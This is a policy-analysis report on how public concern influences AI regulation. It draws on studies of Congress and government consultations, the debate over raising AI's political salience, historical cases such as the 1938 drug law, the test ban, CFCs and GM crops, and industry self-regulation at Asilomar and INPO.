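A second model gives better evidence of who influenced whom. It predicts the attention of the public, Congress and the newspaper from the attention of all three in the previous two weeks. Public attention predicted later attention in Congress, but not the reverse. Public attention accounted for about 9% to 10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. Again the link appeared for AI in general and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition.

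The result for ethics doesn't rule out public influence, as Schiff himself acknowledges. An increase of 13% would matter if it were real, but Congress posted only about two such tweets a week, so the study could easily have failed to detect it. It is clearer that Congress didn't need the public to lead. The share of its AI tweets that discussed ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members presumably picked the subject up from researchers, campaigners or the press, though the study doesn't trace this.

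People who tweeted with the AI hashtag in 2018 were probably keener on the technology than the average voter, and far more of their tweets were about innovation than ethics. The study measures how much people talked about AI rather than how much they feared it.

Even the second model can't establish cause. If an event prompts the public to tweet one week and a senator's office to tweet the next, the public will appear to have led the senator. Schiff acknowledges that he left out focusing events and elections, but doubts that much besides the media and each other brings AI to either group's attention. This seems optimistic, since company announcements and lobbying could easily do so. A tweet from a member of Congress is also only a statement, the weakest kind of result public concern can have. The study shows that Congress noticed the public in the early years of AI policy, but not whether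 it acted on the public's concern.

### Three governments that asked for comments

Governments also ask people directly what they think. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined one AI consultation each in the United States, Colombia and Australia. The American consultation was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Colombia's was about a national plan for adopting AI ethically, and Australia's was about responsible AI in general.

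| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published replies |
| What followed | A report that did not show how comments had influenced it | A final plan after six days, with the draft's structure and content intact | A response linking concerns to measures, and a temporary expert group |

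Hardly anyone took part in the consultations, and the governments made it difficult to do so. The American agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions. Colombia's ministry left the draft plan out of its announcement, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. Australia tried harder, with roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 people. Its consultation also coincided with a public scandal over an unlawful automated system for recovering welfare debts, which may have made people more willing to reply.

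Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on a scale of public participation that runs from informing people to letting them decide. All three had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none counted as "responsive" because none had really changed its policy. This seems too harsh on Australia, whose officials explained how comments had led them to set up the expert group. That is at least a small response, although the group worked only until September 2024.

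The study is good evidence that consultations gave ordinary people little influence over AI policy, but weaker evidence that governments ignore public fear. People who answer a technical consultation differ from those who answer polls. In the American case, the anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, so an agency that followed them might have moved away from what a worried public wanted. A government can also ignore consultation comments and still respond to an election. Under Culpepper's theory, we would expect consultations to have little effect because the subject is technical, few people are watching, and no official loses a seat by ignoring the comments.

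### Should advocates try to raise salience?

These findings bear on whether people who want stricter rules should try to make AI a bigger political issue or keep it a small one.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the 2025 paper whose message test found jobs and children to be the most effective themes, argues for making AI a bigger public issue. AI companies have money and access to officials, and the Trump administration is inclined to help them. As long as few voters care about AI, these advantages decide what happens. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The authors conclude that unless the issue becomes more salient, policymakers "will not act against entrenched interests".

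One proposed strategy is to start from harms that people already care about and then extend the response to larger risks. For example, a law prompted by suicides linked to chatbots could require tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The same measures could later help address catastrophic risks. Its proponents compare this to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single environmental agenda. They admit that the response may never extend that far. A campaign could end with parental controls and content warnings that calm the public without giving anyone power over developers, or it could provoke the industry into organised opposition.

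A forum post, *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, makes a more modest case for public attention to AI. Its author thinks public opinion is much better at stopping things than at starting them. A hostile public encourages whistleblowers and journalists, pushes companies into promises that activists can later hold them to, and creates a risk that some local official or state attorney general will build a reputation by attacking AI. Companies might then spend more on safety, or at least on public relations, even if every bill fails. One reader objected that crude attacks on AI could push people to support faster development. The author accepts that hostility can backfire but thinks this effect is small.

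Anton Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, argues that making AI a prominent issue hands AI policy to forces that nobody in the field can control. Because AI's effects are spread out and hard to see, voters will blame it for unemployment that has other causes, and their anger will depend more on the economy than on the state of the technology. Politicians will attach AI to whatever they already campaign on, such as corporate greed or the conduct of social media companies, so the resulting laws may be popular but fail to address the danger.

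The best part of Leicht's case is that precision matters more in some policy areas than in others. Where any move in the right direction helps, a loud campaign may be worth the risk. He accepts that large-scale redistribution to displaced workers would need such a campaign, and that a loose coalition can block a bad proposal without agreeing on anything else. But he thinks a slightly wrong rule on frontier models can do more harm than no rule, for example by leading companies to keep their best systems for internal use, where outsiders have less say over them. He wants experts and companies to reach compromises on such rules before voters become interested. He answers the objection that this is undemocratic by saying that elected representatives are entitled to try a solution and let the public judge it afterwards.

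The two sides agree more than they appear to. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites Leicht with approval on one point, that nobody should build a popular movement narrowly around AI safety. Leicht himself uses salience as a threat when he tells companies to compromise now because an angry public will impose something worse later. The threat works only if companies believe it, and they may believe it partly because other people are running the campaigns he advises against.

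Some research also counts against each side. The 2025 paper cites Barabas to show that elites decide issues of low salience, but he also found that opinion and policy diverge on highly salient issues, which weakens the case for raising salience. Leicht's argument depends on quiet bargaining producing decent rules, and Culpepper found that it mostly produced the rules that business wanted. Leicht replies that supporters of AI regulation are well funded and already have a place in the discussions, unlike the small groups that once fought the tobacco industry. This is plausible, but a place in the discussions doesn't give them much bargaining power.

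The studies of responsiveness measure whether policy moved in the direction the public wanted, so they can't settle the dispute. Leicht could accept that it did and still object that the law was badly made. A better test would compare AI laws that legislatures passed while voters were paying attention with laws on the same subject that passed with little public attention. Independent experts could score each law on how strong its duties are and how well they fit the danger, without knowing which group it came from. If the prominent laws were stronger and just as well made, Leicht would be wrong about the main drawback of public attention. He would be right if they were stronger on paper but full of duties that nobody could carry out, or if their quality varied wildly.

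If Leicht is right, support for AI bills should also rise and fall with unemployment, prices and the president's popularity, and respond only weakly to what AI systems have done. Researchers could test the promised widening from smaller harms to larger ones by checking whether states that passed laws on chatbots and children were more likely, a few years later, to have required audits or testing of powerful models than similar states without such laws.

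The quiet compromises Leicht describes are harder to study because the people who make them have little reason to publish the details. The useful cases would be those where companies accepted an expensive duty without facing the threat of something worse from an election, ballot measure or scandal.

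## When did alarm about earlier technologies produce binding law?

Untested medicines, nuclear fallout, ozone-destroying spray cans and genetically modified crops all alarmed large numbers of people in the twentieth century, and governments adopted rules on all four. The rules took from a few months to almost ten years, and in the United States they came fastest where Congress already had a bill before it. Many Americans were also alarmed about their personal data after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, but Congress passed no general privacy law.

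### A poisoned medicine and a five-year-old bill

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that patients had already taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). The company's laboratory tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance before 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" went out. The product killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

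The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to search for the elixir, and they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The agency could legally seize it only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no power to seize it.

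On 25 June 1938 President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. According to the FDA's own history, public outcry over the 1937 deaths from the drug Elixir Sulfanilamide reshaped the bill's drug provisions and pushed it through Congress.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin challenge the common scholarly claim that a dramatic event angers the public and the outcry then drives politicians to regulate. They object that hardly anyone had examined the claim, and that showing a law followed a disaster doesn't explain how the disaster brought it about.

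The history of the 1938 bill gives them good reason for doubt. Senator Royal Copeland introduced the first version in June 1933, more than four years before the deaths. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, recalls that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the fight was over how strong it would be. Cavers helped draft the original bill and admits he is a biased judge, but he wrote within months of the events and backs his account with votes and committee reports.

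Cavers also gives evidence that there was no broad public outcry. By his count, the *New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the law, consumer organisations were still writing to ask the FDA what had become of the bill. He blames this mainly on newspapers and magazines that feared losing drug companies' advertising.

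In a later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the law, according to a former FDA employee's review in Asterisk. The press had largely ignored the deaths, most of them among Black men. Sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture, the FDA's parent department, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. If this is right, officials made the disaster politically useful by publicizing an identifiable victim.

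The deaths still mattered a great deal to what the law contained. The drafters of 1933 had instructions to keep the FDA's existing role of catching violations after a product went on sale. Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible. He concedes that the poisoning could well have happened even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier bills. Copeland introduced a separate bill requiring official clearance for new drugs only after the deaths. The Senate passed it without debate, and a similar provision from the House became part of the main law. The FDA may have wanted this power all along, as the *Asterisk* review claims, but the main bill did not include it before the deaths. The poisoning therefore probably explains the law's most important clause much better than it explains why Congress passed a law at all.

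The industry continued to win on other clauses. In March 1938, months after the deaths, Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which the industry preferred. Apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residues, won a clause that made the FDA's rules easier to challenge in court, though negotiators later softened it.

Public opinion may have restrained the companies even when few people were paying attention. Their sales depended on trust built through years of expensive advertising, and Cavers thought they were afraid to defeat regulation outright. If they had, consumers might have concluded that the industry couldn't withstand regulation, and reformers would have started another campaign. The companies' best course was to accept a narrow law that looked adequate. This is only Cavers's reading of their motives, but it describes one way public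 concern could influence a law that few voters had heard of.

### Thalidomide and the leaked story

Public alarm had a clearer role in 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had refused to approve it for sale in the United States because she found the evidence of its safety inadequate. But William S. Merrell, the American company seeking approval, had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to about 1,200 doctors for trials, and doctors later linked the drug to 17 babies born with deformities in the country.

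Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to reform drug regulation was losing momentum when his subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to Morton Mintz of the *Washington Post*, who published it in July. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and in October both houses passed the bill unanimously. The sequence is good evidence that alarm got the bill moving again. But Carpenter emphasises that legislators chose when to alarm the public, and did so to pass a bill they already had.

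The resulting law only partly addressed the problems behind the disaster. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that a drug was effective, but thalidomide did work as a sedative; the problem was that it caused harm. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, points out that the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the older, less demanding rules, and that Merrell withdrew its application voluntarily once the risks became apparent. This is a fair objection to using thalidomide to justify the effectiveness requirement, but a weaker objection to the provisions that tightened control of drug trials, since American patients got the tablets through trials.

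### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive fallout landed on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons, and India's prime minister called for a halt to testing.

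In the United States, worry grew as scientists found strontium-90 in milk. Nuclear explosions produce this radioactive substance, and the body stores it in bones and teeth like calcium. From 1958, researchers in St. Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth so they could measure the strontium-90 in them.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated, but no treaty obliged them to. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. The talks had stalled over inspection. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviet government regarded as spies.

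The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to reduce the danger of war. In July 1963 they dropped underground nuclear tests from the proposed ban, and negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and came into force that October.

It is hard to tell how much public fear contributed to the treaty. The alarm came years earlier, and the missile crisis fits the timing better. The treaty banned the tests that spread the most fallout, as a response to fear would. But each side could also detect those tests without inspectors, so a government that cared only about verification would have chosen much the same ban. Fear of fallout probably did more to start the negotiations and make a treaty popular than to determine when they succeeded.

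The treaty also removed much of the pressure to go further. The three powers continued testing underground, and public protest faded once fallout declined. A treaty against all nuclear tests did not open for signature until 1996 and has never come into force. This is roughly what Wlezien's thermostat model would predict if people cared more about reducing fallout than about reducing the number of bombs.

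The 1963 treaty doesn't fully meet the definition of a binding commitment, because it sets no penalty and lets a country withdraw with three months' notice. France and China never signed it, and France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The three original parties have nonetheless complied with the ban on atmospheric tests for more than 60 years, whereas their earlier voluntary pause lasted less than three years.

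### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, soon loses it, and can then react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer reaches the ground.

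American shoppers began buying fewer aerosol sprays before anyone had measured a loss of ozone or identified a victim. By common estimates, sales fell by more than half over the next few years. Johnson Wax announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed a state ban the same month. In March 1978 federal regulators published rules that ended nearly all use of CFCs in American spray cans.

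Comparison with other countries suggests that public concern had a real effect. In Britain and France, where shoppers reacted far less, CFCs remained in most spray cans well into the 1980s, although scientists there had read the same research. Both countries had large CFC producers with exports to protect, but so did the United States. However, American spray manufacturers gave up little, because hand pumps and other propellants were available and often cheaper.

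Refrigerators, air conditioners and industrial foams were harder to change. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting the ozone layer. It largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Other uses of CFCs grew, and by the mid-1980s world production was about as high as before the scare.

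In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. An environmental group had sued to make the American government regulate the remaining uses of CFCs. In 1986 DuPont and an association of American producers and users endorsed international limits. They expected rules at home and didn't want European competitors to escape them, and DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes. In September 1987 two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would phase out production, after a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining. In 1990 governments agreed on a full phase-out.

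Consumers deserve much of the credit for the 1978 ban. The treaty owes more to new measurements, a lawsuit and producers who wanted their rivals to face the same limits, though the earlier alarm had given the United States rules that it could urge other countries to adopt.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe had required official approval for genetically modified (GM) crops since 1990, before most Europeans had heard of them. In the autumn of 1996, ships from the United States brought in ordinary soybeans mixed with ones that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. The timing was bad for Monsanto because in March the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe.

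Austria banned a GM maize in February 1997, using a clause in European law that let a country act on its own. The British supermarket chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998, and most of its large competitors followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments announced that they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crop or food between late 1998 and May 2004, although no law required this halt. In 2003 the EU adopted permanent rules requiring companies to trace GM ingredients through the supply chain and to label food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient was GM. Since 2015, national governments have also been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops on grounds other than safety, and more than half of them quickly did so.

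Critics think these rules are out of proportion to the evidence of harm. In 2010 the European Commission summarised more than 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years, and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The rules nevertheless depend largely on how a breeder produced a plant. A crop genetically engineered to tolerate a weedkiller faces far more scrutiny than a similar crop produced by older methods, even if farmers use both in the same way. Critics also point to economic harm, such as the chemical company BASF moving its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States in 2012. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay and that the national bans it examined lacked a proper risk assessment.

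Defenders reply that the critics are judging decisions from the 1990s by evidence that mostly came later. Officials had just been badly wrong about beef, and GM soya offered shoppers no obvious benefit in return for any risk. Many opponents also had objections that would apply even if the food was safe to eat, such as the power of a few seed companies, heavier use of weedkillers, or the spread of engineered genes to neighbouring fields.

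This reply seems convincing as a defence of labels, which let people act on their own reasons at fairly low cost. It is less convincing as a defence of the national bans before 2015, because governments justified them as safety measures and the EU's own scientific advisers generally found no new evidence of danger. The rules were also strictest where shoppers could see them. Europe kept importing large quantities of GM soya for animal feed, and meat from those animals needs no GM label.

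### Cambridge Analytica and the law that never came

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained personal data from tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had not agreed to share it. About 270,000 people had installed a personality quiz that also collected data about their friends. Facebook later said up to 87 million people were affected. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress for two days in April, and the company restricted the data that outside apps could collect.

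The Cambridge Analytica scandal had much in common with the cases in which alarm led to binding law. It was easy to explain, a company was clearly to blame, and legislators from both parties said they wanted a law. But Congress passed no general privacy law. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order, so the penalty enforced an existing duty.

Congress came closest to passing a national privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. Both parties could support privacy in general, but they had to settle details that determined who would gain or lose under the law. Companies wanted it to override state laws, which Californian politicians opposed because their state's law was stronger in some respects. Legislators also disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue. A new draft failed over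 similar disputes in 2024.

California passed a privacy law in June 2018, within about three months of the scandal. Before the scandal, a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had written a ballot measure on privacy, for which he collected more than 600,000 signatures. The scandal made the measure a more credible threat, and legislators passed a somewhat milder law in return for the measure's withdrawal.

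### What the cases had in common

The table dates each alarm from the event that brought it to wide attention in the place that made the rule. The exceptions are fallout and ozone, each of which is dated from the event that began the dispute.

| Case | Start of alarm | First change by industry | First binding rule | Years between | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | October 1937: Massengill recalls the elixir | June 1938: US law on drug safety | 0.7 | Identifiable victims; tablets and powder as substitutes; regulator and draft bill; only a slight split in industry |
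| Thalidomide | July 1962 | Earlier in 1962: Merrell withdraws its application | October 1962: US law on drug trials and effectiveness | 0.2 | Identifiable victims, mostly abroad; other sedatives; regulator and draft bill |
| Fallout | March 1954 | None by industry; governments pause tests in November 1958 | October 1963: test ban in force | 9.6 | Identifiable victims; underground tests as a substitute; no regulator or draft at the start |
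| CFCs | June 1974 | June 1975: Johnson Wax drops CFCs | March 1978: US ban on most sprays; September 1987: Montreal Protocol | 3.8 for the US ban, 13.3 for the treaty | No identifiable victims; substitutes for sprays; existing regulators; split industry |
| GM crops | Autumn 1996 | 1998: Iceland removes GM ingredients | February 1997: Austrian ban; September 2003: EU law on labels and tracing | About 0.3 for Austria, 7 for the EU law | No identifiable victims; conventional crops; existing approval system; retailers split from seed companies |
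| US data privacy | March 2018 | April 2018: Facebook restricts apps | No general national law; June 2018: California's law | 0.3 for California | Victims hard to identify; no easy substitute for data-based advertising; regulator with limited powers; draft ballot measure in California only |

The short gaps for the two drug laws are slightly misleading, because alarm shortened the last stage of a process that reformers had begun long before. Measured from when Copeland introduced his bill, the 1938 law took five years.

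Identifiable victims seem to have been helpful but not necessary, since neither CFCs nor GM crops had any. All five cases that led to national or international rules had an available substitute. People could take tablets, governments could test nuclear weapons underground, and shoppers could buy deodorant without CFCs. Facebook's business depended on personal data, and it had no comparable substitute, which may help explain why the industry fought so hard over the details of a privacy law.

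Five successes and one failure can't establish which conditions matter, though. Alarms that led to laws or treaties are easier to find than alarms that didn't, because historians write about those laws and treaties. Someone who already knows how a case ended can also usually find a split in the industry or a draft law to explain the outcome.

Such a list can miss cases like the mass poisoning of 1930, seven years before the elixir. During Prohibition, many poor Americans drank "jake", an alcoholic ginger medicine, and a batch containing an industrial chemical paralysed thousands of them. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, the victims' association claimed 30,000 members but never won federal compensation, and public policy didn't change. The two businessmen responsible initially received only fines and probation. Neighbours, and even some of the victims, blamed the drinkers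 for being irresponsible.

The jake poisoning harmed far more people than the elixir, under the same law and the same regulator. Its victims were identifiable, but few politicians wanted to defend them, and no major reform bill was pending. The political climate was also different before Roosevelt took office, so the missing bill and the stigma can't explain everything. Still, the contrast is strong evidence against any theory that the size of a harm determines the response.

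### Where the comparison with AI holds

Congress was already considering AI bills in late 2026, as it had been considering drug bills before the reforms of 1938 and 1962, so a serious accident could lead it to pass one quickly. The elixir case suggests that such an accident would mainly strengthen the provisions most closely related to it. After a cyberattack by an AI agent, legislators might demand better security from developers but leave tests for biological weapons unchanged.

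AI companies also resemble the drug companies of the 1930s in their dependence on trust. If Cavers was right about the drug makers, we should expect AI developers to support some regulation in public while working to narrow it. Such support would show that they see public concern as a serious commercial risk, but we could infer little from it about how strong a law they would accept.

The comparison is weakest on substitutes. A company that must withhold its best model can offer an older or more restricted one, but it loses much of what it is trying to sell. In this respect, AI is more like Facebook's data than spray cans. A narrower rule might avoid some of that loss. Most customers don't need help with dangerous biology, so a developer can block those requests and still sell nearly everything else, much as the nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests and continued testing underground.

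Outsiders could check the hazards of earlier technologies themselves. Scientists found strontium-90 in teeth, measured ozone from the ground and could test a soybean for engineered genes. Outside scientists can't test an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

Years of research failed to confirm the worst fears about the safety of GM food. This is weak evidence that alarm about AI is exaggerated, because several AI developers have reported that their own tests couldn't rule out catastrophic misuse involving biological weapons, and seed companies never reported such a result. The GM case is more useful as a warning about how to write rules. A law that covers every AI model built with a particular method could burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones built differently.

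Safety testing would be harder to require for AI than it was for drugs in 1938. A few animal experiments or a check of the medical journals would have shown that the elixir was poisonous. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than any set of tests can cover, and its behaviour can change when someone connects it to new tools. Recalls would be harder too. FDA inspectors were able to recover most of the elixir bottles across 15 states, but once people have downloaded a model, neither its developer nor a regulator can recover all the copies.

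## What did scientists and industries do on their own when alarm rose?

Self-regulation means that an industry or profession writes and polices its own rules. Johnson Wax acted alone when it dropped CFCs from its sprays in 1975, but biologists, nuclear utilities and chemical companies each adopted common rules for their field. The rules clearly changed how biologists worked, and they probably changed how nuclear operators worked. Chemical companies that signed up to their industry's rules cut their pollution no faster than those that didn't.

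### What a company gains by holding back

A company may restrain itself to stop a stricter law from passing. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a game. Companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and demand a law, which takes time and money. If they do, the two sides compete over what the law will contain.

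Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public, and a successful campaign for it would cost 6. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns and gains 4. If companies voluntarily make changes worth 5, a law would add only another 5, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the public doesn't campaign. Companies avoid half of the clean-up, and the public gains 5 instead of 4. But if a campaign would cost 9, companies could prevent it with changes worth only a little more than 1. The changes companies offer therefore depend on how easily people can organise as well as on how much they care.

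Maxwell and his co-authors tested this idea on American records of toxic releases. Companies cut their releases more where more people belonged to conservation groups. The researchers treated higher membership as a sign that regulation was a real threat. Places with many conservationists may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that companies respond to organised concern.

Political Science Now's *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* describes experiments in which researchers told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. An industry that wants to avoid a law therefore has a reason to recruit all its companies, even if that means asking little of each.

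Companies may also want to protect a reputation that they share with their competitors. According to Nash, American trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and government considered untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. But every company benefits from a better shared reputation, whether or not it helps to create one. As a result, according to Lenox (2004) in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, some companies may leave the work to others, badly run companies may join to look better, and members may sign the code but make little effort.

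Insurers can push a company toward restraint by charging more or refusing cover, and skilled employees can do so by leaving. De Bettignies and Robinson model companies that profit by letting socially responsible employees correct social problems. In some cases in their model, such a company does best by lobbying for bad rules and then gaining from its good behaviour under them, so voluntary restraint doesn't always mean that a company would welcome a law.

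### The biologists who stopped before the public noticed

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 new methods had made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms into what scientists call recombinant DNA, and many more laboratories could attempt it.

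In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The moratorium had no legal force, but no one is known to have broken it. It was fairly easy to keep because it was narrow, it lasted only about seven months, and the few laboratories able to do the work knew one another and depended on the same funders.

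About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Precautions could be physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, or biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait. Many participants had resisted common rules until lawyers explained on the last evening that an injured laboratory worker could sue them and their universities. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the agreement covered laboratory safety but left out much of what later worried other people.

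The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment and banned some experiments. Any university that received NIH money for this work had to set up a committee to oversee it, and a scientist who ignored the rules could lose funding. Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his NIH grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval.

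The guidelines were close to binding for anyone who depended on those grants, but companies that paid for their own research had no duty to follow them. Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs with recombinant DNA, was founded two months before the guidelines came out. Many companies said they would follow the guidelines, but they objected to revealing trade secrets and to growing no more than 10 litres of bacteria. In 1980 NIH offered companies a voluntary scheme for registering their work, but it still had no grant to withdraw if a company broke the rules.

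Public alarm grew after the scientists had acted. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held crowded hearings on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory with the second-highest level of containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci was openly suspicious of the university. The council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, later extended it, and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of testimony the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law in February 1977. The law covered companies as well as universities, so within the city it closed the largest gap in the guidelines.

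Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977, several of which would have closed the same gap nationally. Biologists who had supported the moratorium lobbied against the bills. They had some new evidence that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and was hard to turn into a dangerous germ. Senator Edward Kennedy stopped pressing his bill that autumn, and none of the bills became law. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978.

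Self-regulation may have helped to defeat the bills by making a law seem unnecessary, as Maxwell's model would predict. But the risks also looked smaller than they had in 1974, which would have been a good reason to drop the bills even without guidelines. Voluntary rules can also make legislation easier, as they did in Cambridge, where the council could adopt a standard that experts had already worked out.

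The first objections to Berg's experiment seem to have come from scientists who simply thought it might be dangerous. Few people outside biology had heard of recombinant DNA, so general public concern can't have caused the moratorium. Anticipated public concern better explains what happened at Asilomar, where several participants warned that if scientists didn't set rules, politicians would.

### Reactor operators who inspect one another

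On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere knew what to look for.

American utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares lessons among them. Claims Journal (2010) reports that they did this on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Carter, but Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* says that they incorporated INPO before the panel published its final report. A committee of utility executives had been coordinating the industry's response since April, so the companies probably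 didn't wait for the panel. They did know, however, that regulators and Congress would read its report.

Slides published by CSIS, a think tank in Washington, describe how the inspections work. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants visits a site and examines how well it performs, a harder test than whether it complies with regulations. The industry helps develop the standards, but INPO has the final decision. If a plant doesn't fix its problems, INPO takes the matter to higher management and eventually to the company's board. Its pressure has led companies to replace executives and shut down reactors.

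INPO didn't have this authority at first. Some members challenged it during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power. Its reports are confidential, which probably makes staff more candid with inspectors but leaves the public unable to check the results. The results are less private within the industry. INPO rates each plant, and chief executives hear at their meetings who has done badly.

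Insurance adds a financial penalty, because a plant's rating affects what it pays for cover. Devanney, a blogger who is highly critical of the official regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He traces INPO's creation to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners must contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than its own insurance covers. This gave each company a stake in how the others ran their reactors. But in 1979 the law capped the contribution at $5 million per reactor for each accident, which was small compared with the roughly $1 billion it cost to clean up Three Mile Island. A stronger reason for creating INPO was probably that another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

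INPO also has the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order a plant to shut down. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting enough change. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then gave the company's board a harsh assessment of its managers, and several senior executives left. Peer pressure worked much better once the company was losing money every day its reactors stood idle.

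The industry's record improved. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Joseph Rees, who published a detailed study of INPO in 1994, thought the organization had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

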